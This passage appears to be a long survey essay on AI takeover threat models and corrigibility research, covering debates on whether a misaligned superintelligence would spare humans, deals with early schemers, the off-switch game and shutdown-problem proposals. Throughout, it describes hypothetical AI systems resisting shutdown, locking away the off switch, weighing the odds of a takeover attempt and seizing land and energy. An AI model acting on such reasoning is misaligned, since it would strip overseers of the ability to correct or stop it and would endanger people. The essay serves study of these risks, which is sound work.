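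Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. Another participant first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a takeover by a misaligned system would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered that estimate to about 20 per cent. These are personal judgements that are not based on measurements.

### Care of the wrong kind

A system that cared slightly about people might still do something to them that they would hate. Soares compares such a system with people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it, to stop wild animals suffering or to suit their own taste. A system that cared about "something kinda like humans" might similarly build an improved imitation and not preserve the originals, which Soares would not count as sparing them.

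In the later thread he said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. The inequality n + w > c leaves this out, because it compares keeping people only with having nothing in their place. If the same sunlight could support some other creature that the system valued at w′, people would be safe only if w were also greater than w′. Needing few resources wouldn't protect them, because the replacement would need equally few. One commenter detests factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens.

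Christiano thought that this misdescribed ordinary kindness. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else. Respecting what others want often means leaving them to run their own lives, which doesn't require a deep theory of what is good for them. He asked Soares to imagine humans meeting a weaker species that they could talk to and had no reason to kill. Would humans who were trying to be nice really do something the creatures considered as bad as murder? Soares was partly persuaded, but he came to think it more likely that the system would keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred.

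Another commenter asked why a system with a trace of kindness wouldn't have traces of other motives too. A system with a trillionth part of goodwill might also take a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in exercising arbitrary power. Christiano agreed that a system might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and said that he was disputing only the prediction of complete indifference. But this concession makes abundance less reassuring, because a system with plentiful resources could satisfy all its minor wants, including the cruel ones.

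Christiano also suggested that a system with no care for people might expect a reward for sparing them. A civilisation elsewhere that has kept control of its AI systems could run simulations in which AI systems wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that behave kindly. A system that can't rule out being in such a simulation has a reason to use a billionth of its resources on people. Soares had argued in a 2022 essay, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, that a capable system has no reason to cooperate with parties whose behaviour doesn't depend on its own. He does think it plausible that a system would store records of human minds and sell them to aliens, though that would be little comfort to people who hope to be left alone. Nobody has evidence about either kind of trade.

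### The years before abundance

The calculations about sunlight apply to a system that has already left the Earth, but at first the Earth would be its only base. If towns and farms use 60 per cent of the country's electricity, sparing them leaves the ministry's computer with 60 per cent less electricity than it could otherwise use, and a w of a billionth would not protect them. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage from *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy and others, in which powerful AI systems first take over the electricity grid and go on to capture the Sun's light only if they need more.

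Christiano thinks it much more plausible that pollution from rapid industrial growth would wreck the Earth's climate than that a Dyson sphere would darken the planet. Waste heat alone could cause the damage. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After between twelve and thirteen doublings of energy use, waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight and warm the planet by tens of degrees. To keep the Earth habitable, the system would have to slow down or move its industry into space. Christiano guesses that this would delay it by about a month rather than a year.

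A system without rivals would lose little by delaying its growth for a month to protect people. A system with a rival could lose much more. If two equally large systems compete and the industry of each doubles every week, a system that pauses its growth for four weeks to protect people ends up one-sixteenth the size of the other, and its share of the total drops from a half to a seventeenth. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one system to gain a decisive advantage so quickly that there would be no long fight over resources.

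People could also still interfere at this stage. Soares points out that a civilisation that has built one superintelligence might build another, and argues that killing people would be easier than watching everyone constantly. This seems right for a weak system, but Christiano answers that a strong one could hold people in check with far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards per person would not use much energy compared with what it takes to keep the person alive.

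Both n and c fall over time, and much depends on which falls first. If the system moves most of its industry into space while it still relies on human crews, sparing people will take only a small share of its resources by the time it stops needing them. If robots replace the crews while the grid is still small, there will be a period when the system no longer needs people but sparing them still takes a large share of its resources. Only a large w would protect them during that period. Robots that can repair power lines look much easier to build than a Dyson sphere, so the second, more dangerous order seems more likely.

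### Trade and the ownership of land

Some economists and commentators think that people need not depend on a superintelligent system caring about them, because it would gain by trading with them. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle usually credited to David Ricardo that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules of energy, and an AI system that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, she spends 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself. The system spends 10 joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making the video.

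But suppose the system could take her 10,000 joules of energy. That is enough to make 500 videos, and it is a thousand times the 10 joules the system saves by trading with her.

Suppose a farmer's work on a field yields 2 units of grain a year, and a superintelligent system's machines would yield 10 on the same field. If her ownership is secure, she can rent the field to the system for anything between 2 and 10 units a year, and both gain. At a rent of 6, her income triples and the system keeps 4. If the system can take the field, it keeps all 10 and she has only her labour to sell. If that labour is worth 1 unit a year to the system and she needs 1.5 units of food to live, she could starve even with a job.

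Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage assumes that each party could refuse to trade and be left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines instead that the dictator of England conquers Portugal and assigns everyone there to whatever work is most efficient. The dictator can still use comparative advantage to decide who should make wine and who should make cloth. But whether the Portuguese gain depends entirely on what the dictator wants, since their alternative is death rather than self-sufficiency. *Comparative advantage and AI* argues more generally that a party with no bargaining leverage may get no better offer than a painless death in return for not fighting back.

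Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault wants a biscuit, he would pay $77 for it only if he couldn't buy the same biscuit for less from someone else.

Optimists about employment usually reply that machines will be used for more valuable work. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at winding bobbins but leaves that job to him, because winding would take time away from the loom. The economics writer Noah Smith argues similarly that people could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything, because computing power will be limited and its owners will use it where it is worth most. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the model's simplifying assumptions fail when conditions differ too much from those it was made for. Abundance is a good example of such a difference. The weaver needs an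 apprentice because there is only one of him, and he would let the apprentice go if he could make a bobbin-winding machine for less than it costs to feed the apprentice.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* defends the optimistic view but concedes that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that the work will feed them. It predicts that demand for human work will persist, partly because people will own the AI systems and spend the gains on things that people make. That may well happen while people's ownership is secure, but a system that nobody can overrule could disregard that ownership, as it could disregard the farmer's title to her field.

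### A ruler that taxes

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, accepts that a superintelligence could take whatever it liked, but argues that it would often choose not to take everything. He treats the system as a ruler who gives no weight to his subjects' welfare but wants the zinc they produce.

If people can punish theft credibly, the system trades. If they can't, but could move to the territory of a rival system, it takes only a little, so as not to drive them away. If they can't move either, the system compares two policies. It can seize everything at once and get S now, followed by a smaller amount s in each later period, because people with nothing left to gain produce less. Or it can tax them and get T in every period. With a discount factor δ, which is higher for a more patient system, it prefers to tax when

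δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, it taxes whenever δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it need not die, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat" rather than plunder. Engineers who give systems short-sighted preferences to make them safer might therefore make them more predatory.

Even a system with only one chance to rob people can't steal what they have not yet produced. If people threaten to produce only enough to live on, the system may do better to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is short-sighted.

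The model assumes that s is smaller than T, so seized land is worth less to the system than a taxed population. In the field example, machines yield 10 units every year after the farmer has gone. If s is 10 and T is 4, the left side of the condition is zero and the right side is 6, so the system seizes the land however patient it is. If replacing people takes a lot of resources at first and brings returns slowly, a more patient system is more likely to do it. Thompson's defence is that the system's own thinking would be too valuable to waste on zinc, but the system would not need to do that thinking if it could build a simple machine for the job. His conditions for catastrophe therefore need to include a fourth possibility, that the system can replace people with something more productive.

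Thompson and Christiano also draw opposite conclusions from rivalry between systems. Systems competing for what people produce have a reason to treat them well, but if the competition is for land and energy, they have a reason to displace people. The outcome again depends on how much people's output is worth compared with the resources they use.

### People as cheap servants

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Stock thinks people would remain useful. He argues that machines do best in a cold vacuum and would gain little from the damp surface of the Earth except people and the materials people extract. People already spend their working lives building data centres, making chips, mining rare earths and expanding the power supply, and they compete for the chance to do so. He suggests that a superintelligence would have no reason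 to get rid of such cheap and willing servants.

This describes the present well, but in the same extract Stock outlines how a system could eliminate humanity. It would wait a hundred years while people built robots, trained them to do everything people do and put machines in charge of vehicles, factories and trade. Then it would switch itself off and the world would go dark. By then people would depend entirely on the system, and the robots would have made human servants unnecessary. Stock offers this to show how easy extermination would be, and he doubts that a system would want it. But on his timetable, people are useful to the system only until they have built the robots that replace them.

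In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a superintelligence would keep people as workers, trading partners or pets. They argue in each case that it could get more of whatever it wanted from something other than happy, free human beings. This reasoning is strong for work and trade, where only the output matters, but weaker for pets. A person who loves a particular dog does not exchange it for a better one, and a superintelligence with that kind of attachment to people would keep them even if substitutes were easier to keep or more entertaining. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows how to produce such an attachment in a machine, so the dispute again depends on how likely a superintelligence is to care about people.

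### Deals while people still have something to offer

If a system's wants take few resources to satisfy, people might be able to trade for its cooperation before it is strong enough to take what it wants. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose offering payment to misaligned systems that can't yet take over, in exchange for admitting their misalignment or working honestly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts, so that they have more to gain from peace than from conflict.

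Whether a system should accept a share of resources instead of attempting a takeover depends on its preferences and its prospects. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. People offer it 1 per cent of all resources, and it thinks they are 80 per cent likely to keep their word. If its preferences are satiable and 1 per cent of resources would give it 90 per cent of its maximum satisfaction, it should accept, because the offer is worth 0.72 and a takeover attempt only 0.3. If its preferences are linear, so that satisfaction rises in proportion to resources, the offer is worth only 0.008, and people would have to offer more than 37.5 per cent of all resources before it should accept. This fits Tarsney's result that power is less tempting to an agent that already expects to do very well without it.

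A deal of this kind gets harder to sustain as the system grows stronger. Once its chance of taking over rises above 72 per cent, even the easily satisfied system does better by trying, unless people have become more trustworthy or it dislikes breaking promises. Each side would also have trouble trusting the other. A company that controls everything a system sees and remembers could easily deceive it about whether a payment had arrived, and the system might have no court to appeal to. People would be relying on a promise they could enforce at first but not after the system had grown stronger.

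## Designs meant to keep human ends in charge

If people can't rely on a deal with a system that will become more capable than they are, they might instead build one that has its own reason to accept correction. Some researchers try to get that reason from the system's goal, which is to do what people want without knowing in advance what that is, so that it has to learn it from them. Others expect the goal to be wrong, and look for a way to keep the system willing to be corrected even then.

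### Assistance games

Stuart Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. He blames this resistance on the way engineers set the robot's task. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that people have very little chance of writing down everything they care about, so a capable machine of this kind will pursue something different from what they want and act to make sure it gets it.

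He proposes an assistance game instead. In the simplest version, a human knows what she wants, and a robot has to satisfy her wants without knowing what they are. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each thing she might want, called a prior, and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does, requests, forbids and leaves alone.

Suppose the minister of supply reaches for the switch in the basement. A computer whose fixed goal is a steady voltage treats this as a threat to the voltage, while one playing an assistance game treats it as evidence that the minister wants something else. Lightning striking the switch would provide no such evidence, so the second computer has a reason to protect the switch from lightning but, so far, no reason to protect it from the minister.

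Russell expects such a machine to avoid changing things when it doesn't know how much people value them. Even a machine that knew nothing about human preferences would act to widen people's options. This nearly reverses the usual argument that a machine would seek power for itself.

He also lists unsolved problems. One is what the machine should do when people want different things, as the farmers and the townspeople do. Another is that preferences change, and a machine could gradually shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, a computer that had trouble heating every house in January might persuade people to like cold houses.

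### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of shutdown to one decision. A robot is considering an action that may help or harm a human. It can act immediately, giving her no chance to stop it; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

They proved that if she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. She lets the robot proceed only when the action is good for her, and a robot that wants what is good for her loses nothing when she stops a bad action.

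To put numbers on this, suppose the ministry's computer wants to close an old power station. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the closure is worth +10 to the country and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. A minister who never errs would approve a good closure and block a bad one, so asking her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

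0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The limit drops quickly as the computer assigns a higher probability to the closure being good.

| Computer's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which asking doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
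| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the first row, a minister who is wrong one time in twenty can overrule the computer. In the second row, her judgement is no worse, but the computer has learned more and estimates that it would serve her better by locking the basement. Deference that rests on uncertainty therefore weakens as the machine learns, and a superintelligence would presumably be the best-informed machine ever built.

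Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The positive term shrinks to zero as σ² does, so a robot that is certain what she wants will wait for her decision only if she never makes a mistake.

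They regard some of this as correct behaviour, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might rate a minister's competence about as low as the car rates the toddler's, and in this design that rating decides whether she gets a switch.

Designers could keep the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A machine that runs a country's food supply would have many, so the loss could be large.

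### People who err, and people who know less

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to make a robot act without asking. In one example, a robot called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But Alice might mumble, lie, or deceive herself about what she likes. If Rob thinks her answer will be misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it expects to do better by booking without asking.

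Rob would still choose to hear Alice's opinion, but Neth argues that learning from someone differs from deferring to her. A robot that only learns from Alice can hear her opinion and then do what it thinks best, while a robot that defers must act on her opinion.

Neth also doubts that machines would always choose to learn. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact revision takes far too much computation in general, and an agent that allows for any chance of error will sometimes do better to refuse information. This argument establishes only that such situations exist. Misleading answers look like the more serious problem, since every human gives some.

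Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled a human with realistic limits, who picks at random between options too similar for her to tell apart. Their robot learns her taste in risotto from her choices between recipes with different amounts of butter. They confirmed that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. They also point out that such choices show which recipe she likes better but not by how much. In the power-station example, the size of the possible loss matters a great deal, because if the computer had underestimated it at −2, it would ignore a minister who erred more than about 2 per cent of the time.

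The cases so far involve a human who makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues including Russell, instead considers a perfectly rational human who can't see everything the machine sees, and shows that the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown. For example, if the lights flicker during a repair that only the computer knows about, a sensible minister might reach for the off switch, and a computer that shares her goals would prefer that she didn't. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game system will respect shutdown under four conditions. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the human has observed. The first is hard to meet when the system knows far more than the human does.

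### Learning first and deferring never

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. A robot with other sources could disable the switch, keep learning, and decide later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, objects that uncertainty about what people want may not keep a machine obedient. It calls this the problem of fully updated deference, which the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An uncertain machine can learn from people without obeying them. It can refuse to be switched off, study people until further study isn't worthwhile, and then act on its conclusions. The result is good if its method for working out what people want is sound, but a faulty method leads it to a wrong goal and leaves it no reason to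 listen. Alexander's example is a system that has wrongly concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It would want to learn the colour, but once it had, it would have no reason to let people stop it.

The method is hard to get right because people's actions are a poor guide to what they want. Russell observes that if a machine assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational, it would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

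*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a machine has an error from the start. In its example, the machine can take a cautious action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. The human knows which group she belongs to. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the machine counts the −50 outcome as a gain of 54.

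In 5 per cent of cases the machine has the fault and the human is someone for whom the risk is disastrous. The machine then takes the risk whatever she orders, and she loses 2.5 on average, more than she could ever gain from the game. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty machine uses its faulty goal to decide whether to obey. A human's command can correct a machine only on matters that the machine treats as open. If engineers force the machine to shut down when told to, she can get 0.9 on average. Carey notes that a wrong prior would do the same damage as the wrong sign.

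Russell gave his answer in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Alexander published, not in a reply to Carey. He argued that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. In his view, a sensible designer would start with a broad prior and let the machine narrow it down while acting cautiously and asking permission. Even if the prior excluded the exactly right goal, but included one that would give people 99.9 per cent of what the right goal would, they would probably still do far better than they could by themselves.

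Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking long before it is certain, once more evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expects that by then, any learning rule people now know how to write would have settled on values far from human ones. Even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does good but can't be switched off.

Alexander thinks the disagreement is essentially about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. Russell's 99.9 per cent doesn't settle this, because he measures the error by how much people lose, and a tiny error in the model could cause a very large loss. For example, a model of human wishes that is accurate except that it omits fresh air could be fatal if a powerful machine acted on it. Carey adds that no machine can reason over every possible set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, each of which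 could introduce another mistake.

*The Veto Variable* draws much the same boundary. Its argument that human override works against almost any agent's goal applies when the agent treats that goal as settled, but not when the agent has well-founded uncertainty about it and a correct model of the humans it learns from.

Alexander reports MIRI's view that nobody knows how to put uncertainty about human preferences into today's leading models, which are neural networks that developers adjust until their behaviour scores well. Russell replied that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that engineers can program directly.

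### Corrigibility as a separate property

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong gave corrigibility its technical meaning in a 2015 paper. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a system without this property to an employee who never changes in response to criticism. An employer can dismiss such an employee, but a system might be able to prevent its own shutdown.

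Carey restates their requirements for a system with a shutdown button. It should

- have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button;
- have no incentive to stop people pressing it;
- have no incentive to press it itself;
- build other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands.

In 2010, Armstrong suggested a method called utility indifference. Designers set the machine's reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would otherwise have expected. If a ministry's computer expects 100 from running the grid and 0 from being off, they add 100 to the value of being off. The computer then gains nothing by resisting when the minister tries to shut it down, or by provoking her into doing so.

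A computer that scores 100 whether or not it is switched off has no incentive to keep the switch working or to disable it. In one of Carey's examples, the machine leaves the button alone because avoiding it would slightly lower its score. In another, it avoids the button for a small gain, perhaps because the parts are useful elsewhere. A computer building its successor would likewise leave out the switch if that saved a few metres of copper wire.

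A larger reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working well. Designers could instead make it indifferent between facing a shutdown button and avoiding it, but then it often has no basis for choosing what to do. If it broke every tie by asking the human, she would be making all the decisions, and an autonomous machine would have little point.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, a machine that behaves as if it will certainly never be shut down, and reports a proof by Armstrong that this is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. An unwelcome side effect in the ministry's case is that the computer would have no reason to keep two months of grain in the warehouses to prepare for a shutdown.

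Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify completely, that could override the rest of the machine even if the rest was full of errors. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. He thought this was feasible but did not provide a design.

### Preferences that don't compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a more general account of why such patches fail in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more.

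One of the conditions that matters is completeness, which means that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose the ministry's computer might stop after one year, or run for ten years and deliver either 5 or 6 units of grain. It has to prefer 6 units to 5 to be useful, and it has to find stopping after one year exactly as good as each ten-year run to be neutral about shutdown. But then the two ten-year runs are equally good, and it has no reason to deliver the extra grain. A useful computer with complete preferences must therefore have a preference about shutdown in at least one of these cases.

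Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which prefer one run to another only if both are the same length. People often have incomplete preferences too. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music usually still can't choose after the law firm adds £100 to the salary, so she didn't value the two careers exactly equally.

Suppose the computer could spend one unit of grain on a lock for the basement, which would raise its chance of running for ten years from 50 to 90 per cent. An ordinary agent that valued long runs would buy the lock. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because it only compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Whether it runs for one year or ten, it is better off not having spent the grain. This gives it a reason to leave the switch alone that doesn't depend on being unsure of its goal, so learning more doesn't remove the reason.

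Critics have long argued that someone could lead an agent with incomplete preferences, one acceptable swap at a time, to an option worse than the one it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. The copper wire is a harder problem, because if removing the switch brings a small gain however long the run, comparing runs of the same length favours removing it. The proposal also covers only when the system stops, so engineers would have to switch it off before giving it a new goal.

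In 2024 Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that shrank whenever an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to pursue their goal well at each length and to choose between lengths at random. This shows that training can produce this pattern of preferences in a simple case, but not that a superintelligence would keep it.

### Ranking obedience above the task

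In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, scores the system on five separate measures: whether it defers to people, keeps the off switch within their reach, and is truthful, how little it disturbs the world, and how well it does its task. He weights these so unequally that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer.

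In Hadfield-Menell's design, a confident computer calculates that the minister is probably wrong and locks the basement. A computer built to Nayebi's design would leave the switch alone despite the same calculation, because the design gives that more weight than being right about the power station. Nayebi proved that such a system is corrigible in the off-switch game even when the human and the machine know different things. For longer sequences of decisions, including ones in which the system creates other systems, he proved an upper limit on the probability of a violation when the system has learned each measure with a small average error.

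A small average error is less reassuring when a very capable planner chooses the situations. The component that measures truthfulness might be accurate in nearly every case but badly wrong in a few, and a system that searches for high-scoring plans may find those few. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can decide whether a system altered by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited period are possible.

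Strict ranking can cause harm even if everything works. Suppose a storm leaves enough power for either the hospital or the ministry's basement, where the switch needs electricity to operate. If the minister is asleep and can't order otherwise, a system that always puts keeping the switch usable first will leave the hospital without power.

### Obedience or good values

Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, argued in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that when people choose imperfectly, a robot that acts on a good model of their preferences will serve them better than one that follows orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a useful feature, as Milli and colleagues thought, or a bug, as Carey thought. Each position is reasonable given its assumption about the model, since disobedience helps people if the model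 is good, but the off switch is their only remaining protection if it is bad.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three kinds of system, each with more freedom to act than the last. An oracle answers questions. In an energy ministry, it would tell dispatchers which districts to supply. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, so it would balance the night's load when told to. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts on its own judgement, so it would run the electricity supply for the good of the country. Bostrom thought a genie and a sovereign differ less than they seem to, because a genie that is safe to command has to understand what people mean and not only what they say. A machine that understands people that well could do much of a sovereign's job.

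In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a sovereign. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. The aim is to serve human ends without making one generation's mistakes permanent. However, the system would overrule living people based on what hypothetical, wiser versions of them would want, and nobody could check what that was. It also isn't clear how much people's improved wishes would agree on.

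In Alexander's summary, people can succeed with either a system so good that they never want to stop it or one they can stop when it goes wrong. He adds that nobody realistically expects to build the first kind on the first attempt, or even the thousandth, which is a strong reason to want the second kind in the meantime.

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano argued that this property might be easier to achieve than critics suppose. A system that tries to satisfy its overseer's present wishes will normally find that she wants to stay informed and be able to correct it, so it will help her do both even if nobody has programmed it to. If it is only roughly corrigible, it will help her find and repair the remaining faults, so a system that starts close enough should become more corrigible. Yudkowsky doubts this because he thinks corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning,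 so that a more capable system would tend to reason its way out of it.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be a system's only goal. If the ministry's computer has the goals of being correctable and keeping the warehouses full, the two will conflict when the minister gives an order that empties the warehouses. A computer whose only goal is to keep its principal, the person or group it answers to, able to understand and correct it would have no such conflict. Harms expects the self-repair that Christiano describes to work best in such a system.

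The drawback is that a purely corrigible computer has no objection of its own to anything its principal does. It would help a minister who had cancelled elections as readily as an elected one. A sovereign system with good values might refuse, but so might one with bad values, for different reasons, and people would have trouble telling the two apart.

### Humans who serve ants

All of these designs assume that people can say something useful about what the system should do. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, asks what happens when the gap in understanding between people and the system is too wide for that. People can't give examples of options they can't imagine, so he supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes short memoirs by the humans. He assumes the alignment works and asks whether the ants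 should be pleased with it.

In the first memoir, the humans gladly build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. Because they do nothing else, they never study disease, and they don't know what to do when an infection destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans are free to plan and find killing anteaters deeply satisfying. They cover the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies so they can kill more anteaters. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

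The next three memoirs restrict what the humans may do. In one, they may study in their spare time but still do only their old jobs, so they identify the fungus killing the ants but keep building bridges. In another, they may only give information, like Bostrom's oracle. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection. In the last, they may take only actions that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

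In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred but everything else may change, so humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants who don't know what a planet is. The ants never leave Earth, because a colony in space would not be a proper ant hill. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer relates this memoir to designs, such as Russell's, in which a machine learns uncertain preferences from behaviour. The memoir resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition even more closely. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the options would no longer be much like an ant.

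The numbers in the off-switch game support the same conclusion. An ant asked to approve an antifungal drug can only guess, so its error rate is about half. In the power-station example, deferring to someone who guesses is worth 9 − 5.5 = 3.5, half of what the computer gets by acting at once. A machine whose aim is to serve such a party well will therefore stop asking it. If the machine always defers, a guess will decide whether the colony gets the drug.

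Unlike ants, people may be able to judge a system's results long after they can no longer follow its methods. A patient who knows no chemistry can still understand that a drug will probably cure her, ask about the side effects, and look at what happened to other patients. This ability helps less when the choice is about what to aim for, as it is with the ants and their spaceship.

Conitzer considers several reasons why the comparison may not apply. Machines may not get much further than a talented person could with a lifetime of study, although he finds this hard to believe. He thinks it more plausible that the first dangerous systems will be far ahead of people in speed or engineering but understand the world less well in other ways, and ordinary alignment methods may suit them. He also allows that some of the memoirs describe lives that ants, or people, might settle for. He complains that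 researchers often speak of superintelligence while designing for something more modest.

Russell also worries that people may grow feeble as machines take over the running of civilisation, even if the machines do exactly what people want. The machines might recognise this and stand back so that people have to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, and he expects people to prefer machines that help a little more than they should. None of the designs above would have stopped the ministry from letting its engineers retire.

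### What developers write down

Companies can't yet install any of these designs in a language model and prove that it works. Instead, they write documents describing how the model should behave, and use these in training. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024, and the comparison here uses the December 2025 version.

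Both companies want their models to accept being switched off. Anthropic asks Claude to put what it calls broad safety above its other values, including its ethics, during the current period of AI development. This means not undermining legitimate human oversight through deception, sabotage, escape, or resistance to shutdown and retraining. Anthropic's reason is close to Carey's. Training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. The company concedes that Claude would have to hold back even when resisting would be right, and it accepts this.

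OpenAI's Model Spec sets a similar rule by restricting the assistant to goals that follow from instructions it has properly received. The assistant may not pursue self-preservation, avoid shutdown or accumulate computing power and other resources as ends in themselves. Omohundro's list of drives includes nearly the same items, but he expected systems to pursue them as means to other goals, so much depends on how a model interprets the limits of its instructions.

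The companies differ more over refusing orders. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and to act as a conscientious objector when it judges a task seriously wrong, even if the order comes from Anthropic. Claude may argue and decline, but may not lie or sabotage the work. Anthropic explains that a model trained only to conform would have no values of its own to guide it if it ever stopped conforming. OpenAI also requires its assistant to refuse some orders, but mainly under rules the company has written, such as a ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. It tells the assistant not to appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. Similarly, Anthropic asks Claude for now to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

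OpenAI sets out a chain of command for whose instructions prevail. Its own root rules come first, and nobody can override them in conversation. System-level rules come next, followed by developers who build products on the model, then users, and finally default guidelines that the others can change. Anthropic gives most trust to itself, then to the businesses that deploy Claude, then to users, but it doesn't treat this as a strict ranking. Users keep some protections that a business can't remove. Anthropic's official decision-making has the final say on safety and oversight. Anthropic bases this on its responsibility for the model under current law and custom, not on any special wisdom.

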